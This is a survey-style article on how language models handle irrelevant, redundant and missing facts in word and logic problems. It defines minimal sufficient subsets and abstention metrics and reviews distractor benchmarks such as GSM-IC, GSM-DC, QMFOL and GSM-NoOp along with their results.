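# Whether Language Models Can Tell Relevant Information from Redundant or Missing Information in a Problem

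## What makes a fact in a problem essential, redundant, irrelevant or missing?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People use language models to solve problems stated in words, from school exercises to medical cases. A problem may contain facts that its solution does not need, or lack a fact that it does need. A careful solver ignores the unneeded facts and points out the missing one. Researchers have tested whether language models do this, mostly with school mathematics, because a tester can prove which facts a mathematical solution needs, while experts in law or medicine may disagree about which facts matter.

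### Sufficient and insufficient problems

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines F(c, q) as the set of answers to a problem's question, *q*, that are correct in at least one situation where all the stated facts, *c*, hold. If the set contains exactly one answer, the problem is sufficient. If it contains several, the problem is insufficient, which the literature also calls "underspecified" or "missing-premise". If it contains none, the facts contradict one another.

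Gu and colleagues call a problem under-specified whenever its set of possible answers does not have exactly one member, so they include contradictory problems. The distinction is worth keeping, because an insufficient problem needs another fact, while a contradictory one needs a fact withdrawn or corrected. *Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks* (Jakovác and Telcs, 2026) separates the two and adds another kind of failure, in which the description lacks the concept that the question is about. For example, a question may be about distance when the description records only which objects are next to each other.

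Adding a fact can remove answers from F(c, q) but never add one. So if a few of the facts in a consistent problem already fix the answer, the remaining facts cannot change it. This makes it possible to look for the smallest groups of facts that do the job. A minimal sufficient subset is a group of stated facts that fixes a single answer and stops doing so as soon as any one of its members goes. Each fact in a sufficient problem then has one of three roles:

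- An essential fact is in every minimal sufficient subset.
- A redundant fact is in at least one of them, but not in all.
- An irrelevant fact is in none. Testers who add such a fact on purpose call it a distractor.

### A worked example

Notebooks cost $3 each. Mia buys 4. They cost $12 in total. She pays with $20. The shop is 2 km away. How much change does she get?

The answer is $8. A solver can find it by multiplying the price by the count and subtracting the result from the payment, or by subtracting the stated total from the payment. The minimal sufficient subsets are therefore {price, count, payment} and {total, payment}.

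| Fact | Role | Effect of deleting this fact alone |
|---|---|---|
| Price, $3 | Redundant | Still solvable, from the total |
| Count, 4 | Redundant | Still solvable, from the total |
| Total, $12 | Redundant | Still solvable, from price and count |
| Payment, $20 | Essential | Insufficient |
| Distance, 2 km | Irrelevant | Still solvable |

Without the price, the solver can still subtract $12 from $20 to get $8. If the price and the total are both missing, the answer can't be determined, because Mia would get $12 back if notebooks were $2 each and $8 back if they were $3 each. Neither fact is essential, but the solver needs at least one of them. Of the 32 possible selections from these five facts, 10 are sufficient to solve the problem.

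The example contains redundancy because the total equals price times count. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026), a mathematical study of how much input a decision needs, proves that there is only one minimal sufficient set when inputs can vary freely and independently. Two different minimal sets can exist when inputs depend on each other, as in a log where two settings always occur together.

Machine learning researchers faced the same problem decades ago, when they wanted to know which features of their data a prediction needed. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) gives an example with five yes-or-no features. The correct label is "yes" when exactly one of features 1 and 2 is "yes". Feature 4 is always the opposite of feature 2, and feature 5 the opposite of feature 3. A predictor therefore needs feature 1 and either feature 2 or feature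 4, while features 3 and 5 are useless. Four definitions of relevance then in use gave odd results on this example. Under one, every feature was relevant, under another, none was, and under the remaining two, only feature 1 was. The paper therefore split relevance into strong and weak, which correspond to "essential" and "redundant" here. Features 3 and 5 carry the same information as each other but are still irrelevant, because neither helps predict the label. Similarly, repeating the distance to Mia's shop in metres would not make the distance redundant in the sense used here.

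The closest formal precedent is *Redundancy in Logic I* (Liberatore, 2018), which sorts the clauses of a logical formula by whether they appear in all, some or none of the smallest subsets that keep the formula's full meaning. By this standard, the distance to the shop would be necessary, since nothing else in the story implies it. For a single question, however, the remaining facts only have to preserve the answer. If the question were how far away the shop is, the distance would be the only essential fact and everything about money would be irrelevant.

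Liberatore also proves that checking whether a clause is necessary is simpler than checking whether it is useless. To check whether a clause is necessary, a tester can remove it and see whether the remaining clauses still imply it. That doesn't show whether the clause is useless, because it might be needed once another clause is removed. For example, deleting only the price of the notebooks doesn't change the answer, and neither does deleting only the distance. To tell the two apart, a tester has to delete facts in combination, which is easy with five facts but laborious with fifty.

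Test names do not always distinguish redundant facts from irrelevant ones. *CogMath* (2025), a set of tests modelled on the stages of human problem solving, has a "redundant condition" test that adds irrelevant conditions. Readers comparing results across papers therefore have to check what each test added or removed.

### What is missing when something is missing

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a collection of problems that each lack a fact, gives the most careful definition of a gap. It treats a problem as a constraint satisfaction problem, with a list of variables, the values each could take, the constraints that link them, the values stated in the text, and a target variable. The problem is underspecified if and only if the constraints and stated values together do not determine the target. In a small example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many are left.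 The constraint is y = x₀ − x₁ and the text states x₁ = 1, but y cannot be determined without x₀. When the facts are consistent, this condition is equivalent to F(c, q) containing more than one answer.

Li and colleagues then define a "sufficient set" as a set of variables whose values, if the solver learned them, would determine the target. A sufficient set covers what the solver still has to find out, whereas a "minimal sufficient subset", despite the similar name, consists of facts already given in the problem. They call a problem "1-sufficient" if one more value is enough to solve it, and *QuestBench* concentrates on this case.

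A problem can have more than one such set. If the price and the total are both deleted from Mia's problem, learning either one makes it solvable. A solver could therefore ask either "What does a notebook cost?" or "What did they cost altogether?", and a test that accepted only one of these questions would wrongly reject the other.

Li and colleagues set ambiguity aside as separate from underspecification. An ambiguous text has several readings, each of which may be a complete problem with a single answer. An underspecified problem is still missing necessary information after the solver has chosen a reading.

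### Three abilities that tests often mix

The definitions make it possible to ask separately about three things a model might be able to do.

One ability is ignoring an irrelevant fact while solving a problem. The tester adds such a fact, called a distractor, and compares the rate of correct answers with and without it. Only the final answer is scored, so a model can do well without being able to identify which fact was irrelevant.

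Another is naming a fact as unneeded, either in reply to a direct question or by picking out the facts that a solution requires. Redundancy complicates the scoring. In Mia's problem, a model can correctly set aside either the total or both the price and the count, but not all three. Mistakes also differ in their consequences. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) describes models that had to select the premises of a logical proof. It separates selections that include unnecessary premises, which still allow a valid proof, from selections that lack necessary ones, which do not.

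The last is recognising a gap. The tester removes facts until the problem is insufficient, so the right response is no longer a number. Such a test can easily measure something else by accident. *CogMath* deletes a necessary condition and treats a model that still gives the original answer as having matched the problem to a memorised one. That is a reasonable sign of memorisation, but a different answer doesn't show that the model recognised the gap. The model could have reached it by inventing a price of $4 for Mia's notebooks.

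Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. Li and colleagues found that naming the missing fact correlated only weakly to moderately with solving the complete problem or with noticing that it was incomplete. Gu and colleagues also distinguish between whether a model recognizes anywhere in its output that a fact is missing, which they call detection, and what it finally does about it.

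### Gaps in the problem and gaps in the model's knowledge

A model can also fail to answer a complete problem because it lacks some knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets on when models should decline to answer, gives a clear case where the gap is in the problem instead. A vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give. Nobody can answer without the dog's weight, however much they know about prednisone. *AbstentionBench* separates such "underspecified context" from questions that have no agreed answer, where further details would not help, and from "stale" questions about events after the model's training, which may have definite answers that the model could not have learned.

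F(c, q) does not depend on who is solving the problem, but some researchers deliberately define sufficiency relative to a model. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, measure how sufficient a body of evidence is by how often a given model answers correctly from it, so the same evidence can be enough for one model and too little for another. This suits a practical decision, such as whether a diagnostic system should answer now or order another test, but not a test of judgement about the problem itself, since a model could score well by recalling or guessing what the text leaves out.

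F(c, q) still depends on some shared background knowledge. For example, Mia's problem doesn't include the fact that change is payment minus cost. A tester has to decide how much of this knowledge to expect a solver to have, which is usually easy in school mathematics.

### The school problems that most tests modify

Researchers usually take their problems from GSM8K, a dataset that *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced at OpenAI. It contains about 8,500 problems by human writers, 7,500 for training and the rest for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The text does not say that a dozen is twelve, but the problem still gives enough information because that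 fact is background knowledge.

Leading models solve nearly all the original GSM8K problems, so the benchmark no longer separates strong models from each other. Their high accuracy is useful here because, if one of them fails after a tester adds or removes one fact, weak arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason.

Ordinary problems already contain redundant facts. In one GSM8K problem, six people attend a party; half of them drink three sodas each, two drink four and one drinks five. If these groups make up the whole party, a solver can work out the six from the other numbers, so the problem is still solvable without it. A tester who deletes a number at random and declares the problem unsolvable will therefore sometimes be wrong. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, guard against this error by removing one sentence that contains a number and then checking that the problem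 has become unsolvable.

Some of the reference answers are also wrong. In one problem, a party starts with 36 sodas and the guests drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22, which leaves 14. The solution printed in the paper by Cobbe and colleagues adds an unexplained 3 to the number drunk and gets 11. They estimated that fewer than 2 per cent of the problems had serious errors. A later revision, GSM8K-Platinum, removes ambiguous or flawed problems and corrects wrong answers; according to *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026), it keeps 1,209 of the 1,319 test problems. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists other faulty problems, including one where 107 of 134 models chose a reading inconsistent with the reference answer. Any test built on GSM8K will have the same flaws unless its makers find and remove them.

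### Training terms

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a mid-sized model to give the final answer without this reasoning, its score fell from 20.6 to 5.2 per cent.

After initial training on large amounts of text, a model usually goes through further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example responses to make similar ones more likely. This is a large part of how they produce instruction-tuned models, which follow requests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose solutions the developers already have, a program checks each answer, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Developers use this method to make reasoning models, which write long chains of thought. An insufficient problem has no solution to check against, so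 developers can use it in this training only if they reward some other response.

### Measuring abstention

A model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer, whether by saying that information is missing, asking for it, or answering only under a stated condition. For example, if a problem gives neither the price of a notebook nor the total, the answer "If a notebook costs $3, she gets $8 back" is an abstention. Abstaining on a problem that gives enough information is called false abstention.

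Recall is the share of insufficient problems on which a model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that are correct. Suppose a model is given 100 insufficient and 100 sufficient problems and abstains on 60 of the former and 20 of the latter. Its recall is 60 per cent and its precision 75 per cent. A model that always abstained would have a recall of 100 per cent, so high recall alone is little evidence that a model can tell the two kinds of problem apart. Precision depends on the mix of problems. If the same model were given 1,000 sufficient problems instead of 100 and still abstained on a fifth of them, its precision would drop to 23 per cent. Its rate of false abstention, the share of sufficient problems on which it abstains, would stay at 20 per cent. Some papers report F1, a single score that is high only when recall and precision are both high.

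Models can word an abstention in any way, so testers often use another language model, called an LLM judge, to decide whether a response counts as one. The judge that Kirichenko and colleagues used agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time, so small differences between models' scores on such a test deserve little weight.

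## Which irrelevant facts mislead models, and by how much?

In 2023, adding one irrelevant sentence to each school math problem lowered a leading OpenAI model's accuracy by about 23 points. In 2026, adding twenty irrelevant rules to a logic problem lowered the strongest models' accuracy by only a point or two, although a weaker model lost 26 points. The drop depends largely on how closely the irrelevant facts resemble the relevant ones and on how much reasoning the problem needs.

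### One extra sentence

Most later work starts from an experiment by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 1,000 problems from GSM8K's training set and chose 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Sixty take two steps, and the others take up to seven. They inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question in each problem. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The inserted sentence says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

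The inserted sentences came from templates that varied three factors independently:

- **Topic.** In a problem about tickets for fairground rides, an in-topic sentence gives the distance that someone rides to the bus station, while an off-topic sentence gives someone's shoe size.
- **Name overlap.** The sentence is about either someone linked to a character in the problem, such as "Jeanne's neighbor", or a stranger called Ada.
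- **Number range.** A number is "in range" if it is within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution.

Combining these factors produced the 58,052 variants in the GSM-IC dataset. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the added sentences were acceptable English and did not change the solution. To save money, they tested models on 4,000 randomly chosen variants, about 40 for each original problem.

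They measured micro accuracy, the share of all variants that a model solves, and macro accuracy, the share of original problems for which it solves every variant. Dividing either score by the model's accuracy on the 100 unmodified problems gives a normalised score, which separates the effect of distraction from general weakness at mathematics.

The table gives results for OpenAI's code-davinci-002 with four prompting methods. Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model a worked example. Least-to-most prompting shows it how to split a problem into smaller ones. Program prompting has it write Python code, which a computer then runs. Zero-shot prompting includes no example, only an instruction to think step by step. The last two columns use self-consistency, in which the model writes 20 solutions and the most common answer is used.

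| Prompting method | Unmodified problems (%) | Micro (%) | Macro (%) | Micro, 20 solutions (%) | Macro, 20 solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95 | 72.4 | 6 | 88.1 | 30 |
| Least-to-most | 94 | 77.5 | 18 | 93.4 | 45 |
| Program | 83 | 54.4 | 5 | 74.6 | 13 |
| Zero-shot | 44 | 29.0 | 1 | 64.3 | 1 |

Shi and colleagues say that no more than 18 per cent of the problems the model first solved stayed solved under every distractor. But that figure is the share of all 100 problems, and the share of the 94 that least-to-most prompting solved without distractors is 19 per cent.

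Macro accuracy is a harsh measure. A model with an independent 95 per cent chance of solving each variant would solve all 40 variants of a problem only 13 per cent of the time. The macro scores therefore show how rarely the model solved a problem despite every distractor, while the micro scores are a better guide to how much an ordinary distractor lowers accuracy.

### What makes a fact distracting

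The topic of the irrelevant sentence made the largest difference. With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 solved 63.1 per cent of the variants with an in-topic sentence and 80.7 per cent of those with an off-topic one. Name overlap mattered less. The model solved 68.3 per cent of the variants when the sentence used a name linked to the problem and 76.6 per cent when the name was unrelated. Whether the sentence's number was in the same range as those in the problem made a difference of about four points under chain-of-thought prompting, but almost none under least-to-most prompting (77.2 per cent in range, 77.8 per cent out of range). Shi and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on how much the wording of the irrelevant sentence overlaps with that of the problem.

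Some of the errors came from using the wrong number. One problem asks how much Maria spends on soap in a year if she buys an $8 bar that lasts two months. The correct answer is $48. When the problem also mentioned a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months, the model with least-to-most prompting treated Maria as buying soap every 10 months and answered $960. With chain-of-thought prompting, it answered $96, the cost of buying a bar every month. That calculation doesn't use the 10, so an irrelevant fact can lead to a wrong answer even when the model doesn't use its number.

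Distractors without numbers can also mislead models. In *Consistency of LLMs to Comparative Statements in Mathematical Reasoning Tasks*, San, Son and colleagues (2026) inserted remarks such as "One of the apples was tastier than average" into problems from GSM8K and two other mathematics datasets. They wanted to know whether models could tutor students, whose writing often contains similar irrelevant details. In the worst cases, the accuracy of open models fell by more than 30 per cent. Repetitive remarks reduced accuracy more than varied ones.

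Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, tried to make distractors that fit the story better. They argue that a distractor about Claire's father is easy to dismiss because he has no other part in the problem. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write distractors about things already in the story, then criticise and revise them. In one problem, Albert buys large and small pizzas, and the distractor gives the number of slices in a medium one. Llama2-7B, a small open model, scored 62.0 per cent on the original problems and 40.2 per cent on these, compared with about 56 per cent on two earlier sets with distractors. Only language models checked that the distractors left the answers unchanged, so part of the 22-point drop may come from problems whose answers did change.

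*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in five models using *CogLoadBench*, a set of tests it introduced that change how a task is presented but keep its content. Distractors hurt performance most when they overlapped with the information needed for the solution. Accuracy on mathematics held up fairly well as the number of distractors increased moderately, while accuracy on analogies fell faster.

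*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) added an irrelevant sentence before questions that tested factual recall. The sentence was about physics, the geography of another country, or a different fact about the country in the question. All three kinds lowered the model's internal score for the right answer. A lower score doesn't always change the answer, which may be why off-topic sentences do less harm in tests that count only errors.

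There is also some evidence about where the error arises. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) rebuilt GSM-NoOp, a test that inserts tempting but supposedly irrelevant clauses, and traced Llama-3.3-70B's failures to the stage at which it selects the operations to perform.

### Prompts that reduce distraction

Self-consistency, which takes the majority answer from 20 sampled solutions, helped most in GSM-IC. It raised micro accuracy from 72.4 to 88.1 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting and from 77.5 to 93.4 per cent with least-to-most. With either method, at least one of the 20 solutions was correct for 99.7 per cent of the variants, so the model could solve nearly all of them, though not on every attempt. But the best macro score was only 45 per cent, meaning that for more than half of the original problems, at least one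 distractor still led to a wrong majority answer.

Shi and colleagues also put a distractor in the worked example. They added to a problem about apples that Liz has 4 peaches, a fact the solution did not use. This raised micro accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting from 72.4 to 76.8 per cent. Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" instead raised it to 77.8 per cent, and doing both raised it to 78.1, so the two methods seem to have largely the same effect. Neither made the model noticeably worse at ordinary GSM8K problems.

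Giving more examples helped less. Using four worked examples in the prompt instead of one raised accuracy on ordinary problems from 60.3 to 66.3 per cent, but accuracy on GSM-IC problems with more than two steps fell from 70.8 to 69.4 per cent.

Worked examples with distractors may not help every model. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) describes tests of Llama-2 models given worked examples that contained irrelevant numbers. On complex problems, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse as the share of these examples rose, while larger models stayed fairly stable.

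### More distractors and longer solutions

GSM-IC adds only one sentence to problems that mostly take two steps. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a benchmark whose problems are built from diagrams to vary the number of distractors and the length of the solution separately.

A program first builds a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. No chain of arrows leads back to its start, so the quantities can be calculated in order. The program picks out the path that leads to the quantity in the question. It then adds distractor nodes, which may depend on quantities on this path but never affect them. It uses templates to turn every node and arrow into an English sentence, then shuffles the relevant and irrelevant sentences together.

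In a simplified version of one GSM-DC problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. How many Meat Markets does the Arts Campus have? The solution goes from 3 T&T Supermarkets to 4 Zion Markets to 16 Meat Markets. GSM-DC keeps only the remainder after division by 5, to avoid large numbers, so the expected answer is 1. One distractor gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on another campus. Another defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of the three quantities in the solution. A solver can work out that sum, but the answer doesn't depend on it.

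Because the program knows the path, it can score the written reasoning as well as the answer. Each score is either 1 or 0 for a whole solution:

- Step accuracy is 1 if every equation is arithmetically correct and uses only quantities that the solution has already defined.
- Path accuracy is 1 if every required dependency appears and no extraneous quantity does, whether or not the values are right.
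- Answer accuracy is 1 if the final answer is right.

Yang, Huang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and one to fifteen distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43 per cent with one distractor to 19 per cent with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26 to 2 per cent. Answer accuracy also declined but stayed relatively high, so users would have received wrong answers less often than the step accuracy implies. Both models' step accuracy was below 50 per cent even with one distractor, which suggests that the strict scoring, and perhaps the unusual arithmetic, also lowered the scores.

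Adding distractors raised the error rate faster on problems with more steps. Yang, Huang and colleagues describe this with a power law, E ∝ m^δ, where E is the error rate, m is the number of distractors and δ measures how sensitive the error rate is to m. For Grok-3-Beta, δ was about 0.11 with two steps and 0.49 with five, so doubling the number of distractors would multiply the error rate by 1.08 on two-step problems and by 1.40 on five-step ones.

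This can only be a rough description, because if the error rate on five-step problems starts at 57 per cent, an exponent of 0.49 takes it past 100 per cent at four distractors. The step accuracies for one and fifteen distractors imply an exponent of about 0.13. The finding that distractors did more harm when the solution was longer is more trustworthy than the size of the effect.

### Logic problems with irrelevant rules

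Researchers have also tested newer models with logic problems, where they can prove that a distractor is irrelevant. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated 2,880 problems about the properties of things such as foods or animals. A typical rule is that no perishable food served hot is sour. The model has to label a conclusion as true, false or unknown. The problems vary in depth (the number of rules in the basic chain) and width (the number of extra conditions or alternatives in those rules).

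A distractor in *QMFOL* is a rule that mentions some of the same properties as the real rules but does not change whether the conclusion follows. The generator creates distractors by copying a real rule and replacing one of its properties with a new one, or by linking a property from the real rules to up to four new properties. A language model translates the problem into English and then back into logic, and a theorem prover checks that the label is still correct.

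The table gives accuracy on problems with 0, 10 and 20 distractor rules. Each percentage comes from 576 problems.

| Model | No distractors (%) | 10 (%) | 20 (%) | Change in points, 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.8 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.4 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 92.4 | 91.0 | 89.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2 | 92.2 | 87.9 | −9.4 |
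| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 79.0 | 76.6 | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1 | 60.9 | 54.7 | −13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 87.7 | 73.1 | 66.2 | −21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 62.0 | 50.3 | −26.4 |

With distractors, Gemini 3.1 Pro made seven errors instead of two, and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning made 21 instead of 11. These models date from early 2026 and already have successors, so the best current models may lose even less accuracy on problems of this kind. Accuracy without distractors is a poor guide to robustness. Qwen3.5-27B scored about five points higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning before distractors were added, and about two points lower afterward.

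The net change includes answers that went from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, for example, failed one problem about animals when it had no distractors but solved it when it had five. Across all the models combined, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Adding twenty extra rules also makes a problem about 600 tokens longer (tokens are the word fragments that models process). To separate the effect of length from the effect of the rules' content, Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of the placeholder text "Unimportant Content" to the problems without distractors. Qwen3-32B scored 75.7 per cent on these, compared with 76.7 per cent on the originals and 50.3 per cent with the real distractors, so length by itself explains almost none of its decline. They ran this check only on Qwen3-32B, and a repeated placeholder is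 very easy to recognise as filler, so the result doesn't show whether twenty well-formed rules on a completely different subject would have been harmless.

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open models a four-step chain of rules of the form "if X₀ then X₁", with random labels in place of words, and mixed in up to 128 irrelevant rules that shared no labels with the chain. Nine of the models never fell below 95 per cent accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B was the first of the other seven to fall below that level, at 32 irrelevant rules. The lowest accuracy was 65 per cent, from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 at 64 irrelevant rules.

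Two weaknesses in the test make this apparent resistance to distraction less certain. There were only 20 problems at each level, so a score of 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 76 to 99 per cent. The correct answer was also always "true". Four of the nine unaffected models were instruction-tuned, and in another part of the study these four usually answered "true" even when a premise contradicted the chain. Their high scores are therefore weak evidence that they picked out the relevant rules.

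The contrast with *QMFOL* still fits the pattern in GSM-IC. Qwen3-32B lost a third of its correct answers when given twenty distractor rules that shared properties with the real ones, while many smaller models coped with 128 rules that shared nothing. The two tests also differ in other ways, since *QMFOL* problems have five to twenty steps and rules with several conditions. Islam and colleagues also found that most models could follow a chain of 128 steps without distractors. Long chains and unrelated rules were each manageable alone, which is consistent with GSM-DC's finding that distractors do more harm when the reasoning is long.

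Unrelated premises can also lower the accuracy of stronger models. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy fell from roughly 93 to 90 per cent for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as the number of premises about unrelated things rose. GPT-5's accuracy fell more, from 94 to about 82 per cent, when the testers replaced every premise with an equivalent one, such as "B is behind A" for "A is in front of B".

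An irrelevant fact can also arrive after a model has given an answer. *DERELAB* (2026) tests this by adding new information turn by turn, and the model should change its conclusion only when the information bears on it. On the easy problems, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer in response to irrelevant updates 36.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.9 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 0.2 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Yet Qwen3-32B was the model that twenty distractor rules hurt most in *QMFOL*. A model can evidently ignore a single irrelevant update and still make mistakes when it faces many rules that resemble the ones it needs.

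### Does more reasoning help?

Zheng and colleagues tested two of the models in *QMFOL* both with and without extended reasoning. Twenty distractors lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 21.5 points without extended reasoning and by 2.6 points with it. GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.4 and 1.7 points, respectively. Each comparison uses one model and the same problems, so this is good evidence that extended reasoning protects against distractors of this type.

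*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a different result from a test that added an irrelevant passage, or red herring, to questions from a graduate economics exam. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the red herring lowered their accuracy as much as it did for models with no reasoning mode. Comparing different models is less clean than switching reasoning on and off in one model. The kind of distractor may matter too. A solver can check whether a logical rule leads to the conclusion by following it, but deciding whether a passage bears on an exam question takes judgement about economics.

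Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found that with distractors present, accuracy fell as models wrote longer chains of thought. They attribute this to models misreading the noise more as they go on. Causation could also run the other way, with models writing more on problems that confuse them.

### Misleading passages in long documents

Lee and colleagues studied a more practical setting, in which a model receives documents from a search or the record of an earlier conversation. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, adds a random document, a random conversation, or a "hard negative" to problems from 11 existing datasets. A hard negative is text that a language model has written to resemble the task without helping to solve it.

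The type of distractor could make a very large difference. On one dataset of questions that require combining several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84 per cent with no distractor, 81 per cent with a random document and 33 per cent with a hard negative. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics contest, the type hardly mattered, and the model's score fell from 87.7 per cent to between 81 and 83 per cent with any of the three types. Other models showed a different pattern. A hard negative lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 76.0 to 41.4 per cent on the AIME problems, but only from 70.0 to 63.3 per cent on the multi-document questions.

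The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80 per cent, is for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and comes from a harmonic mean, a type of average that a single very low score can pull down. This model's score on one tool-use task fell from 10.2 to 0.8 per cent. With an ordinary average of the same 11 scores, the drop is about 45 per cent.

In *THE FIRST DROP OF INK*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured how accuracy falls as the share of misleading passages grows. They gave open models a question, one passage that contained the answer, and enough other text to fill a context of up to 128,000 tokens. The misleading passages, or hard distractors, were Wikipedia passages on the right topic that did not contain the answer. The remaining filler was either random passages or a few simple sentences repeated. The total length stayed fixed, so any change in accuracy came from the mixture.

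In one set of questions, raising the share of hard distractors from zero to 10 per cent caused 58 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss. If the decline had been steady, that increase would have caused only 10 per cent. A tenth of a context this long is roughly a hundred passages, so the result doesn't show that one or two misleading passages would do the same damage, although the paper's title suggests that a very small amount is enough.

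Gao and colleagues explain the curve by attention, the set of weights that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. The weights add up to one, so text that attracts more attention leaves less for everything else. If p is the share of hard distractors, the attention on the correct passage is approximately

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

where a is the total pull of the distractors if they were all easy, b is their pull if they were all hard, and c is the pull of the remaining text. All three are relative to the correct passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the measurements implied that b was about 340 times a. At a share of 10 per cent, the hard distractors therefore account for 0.1 × 340 / (0.1 × 340 + 0.9), or about 97 per cent, of all the attention that goes to distractors. Adding more of them makes the total larger, but the correct passage has by then already lost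 most of the attention it had.

If this is right, removing some of the misleading passages should help very little. Gao and colleagues tested this by removing text in stages from two 131,000-token contexts. They removed hard distractors from one that was 80 per cent hard distractors, and random passages from one that was 80 per cent random passages. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both until about 47,000 tokens were left, so that gain came from shortening the context. The choice of what to remove began to matter only below that point. By 27,000 tokens, hard distractors made up just 3 per cent of the first context, and accuracy was clearly higher there than in the second. The effect of length doesn't contradict the *QMFOL* check, which added only 600 tokens.

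## Is a model wrong to use a fact that the tester calls irrelevant?

The experiments so far count a model as wrong if an added fact changes its answer. That is fair only if the fact is irrelevant. In *QMFOL*, a theorem prover confirmed that the extra rules changed nothing. Problems in everyday English have no such guarantee, and most of the errors in one widely discussed test may come from added facts whose irrelevance is doubtful.

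### The GSM-NoOp experiment

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. For a variant called GSM-NoOp (a "no-op" is a programming instruction that does nothing), they added a statement that looks relevant but requires no calculation. Each model saw eight worked examples before the question.

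In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives accuracy for seven of the 25 models. The "needed clauses" column covers harder problems with two extra clauses that the solver must use, such as a discount on a phone bill.

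| Model | Nothing added (%) | Two needed clauses (%) | One irrelevant statement (%) | Change in points from the irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 | −15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 | −28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 | −31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 | −37.6 |
| Llama3-8B, instruction-tuned | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 | −56.0 |
| Gemma2-27B, instruction-tuned | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 | −58.3 |
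| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 | −62.7 |

All seven models did worse with one irrelevant statement than with two clauses that made the problem harder, so extra length is an unlikely explanation. The paper's headline drop of up to 65 per cent appears to compare Phi-3-mini's 18.0 per cent with its 83.7 per cent on the full GSM8K test set. This drop is in percentage points, and the like-for-like difference is 63.

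Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models match a problem to similar ones from their training instead of reasoning about it. They suggest that training problems contained only the information their solutions needed, so models learned to turn every statement into an operation. For example, models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

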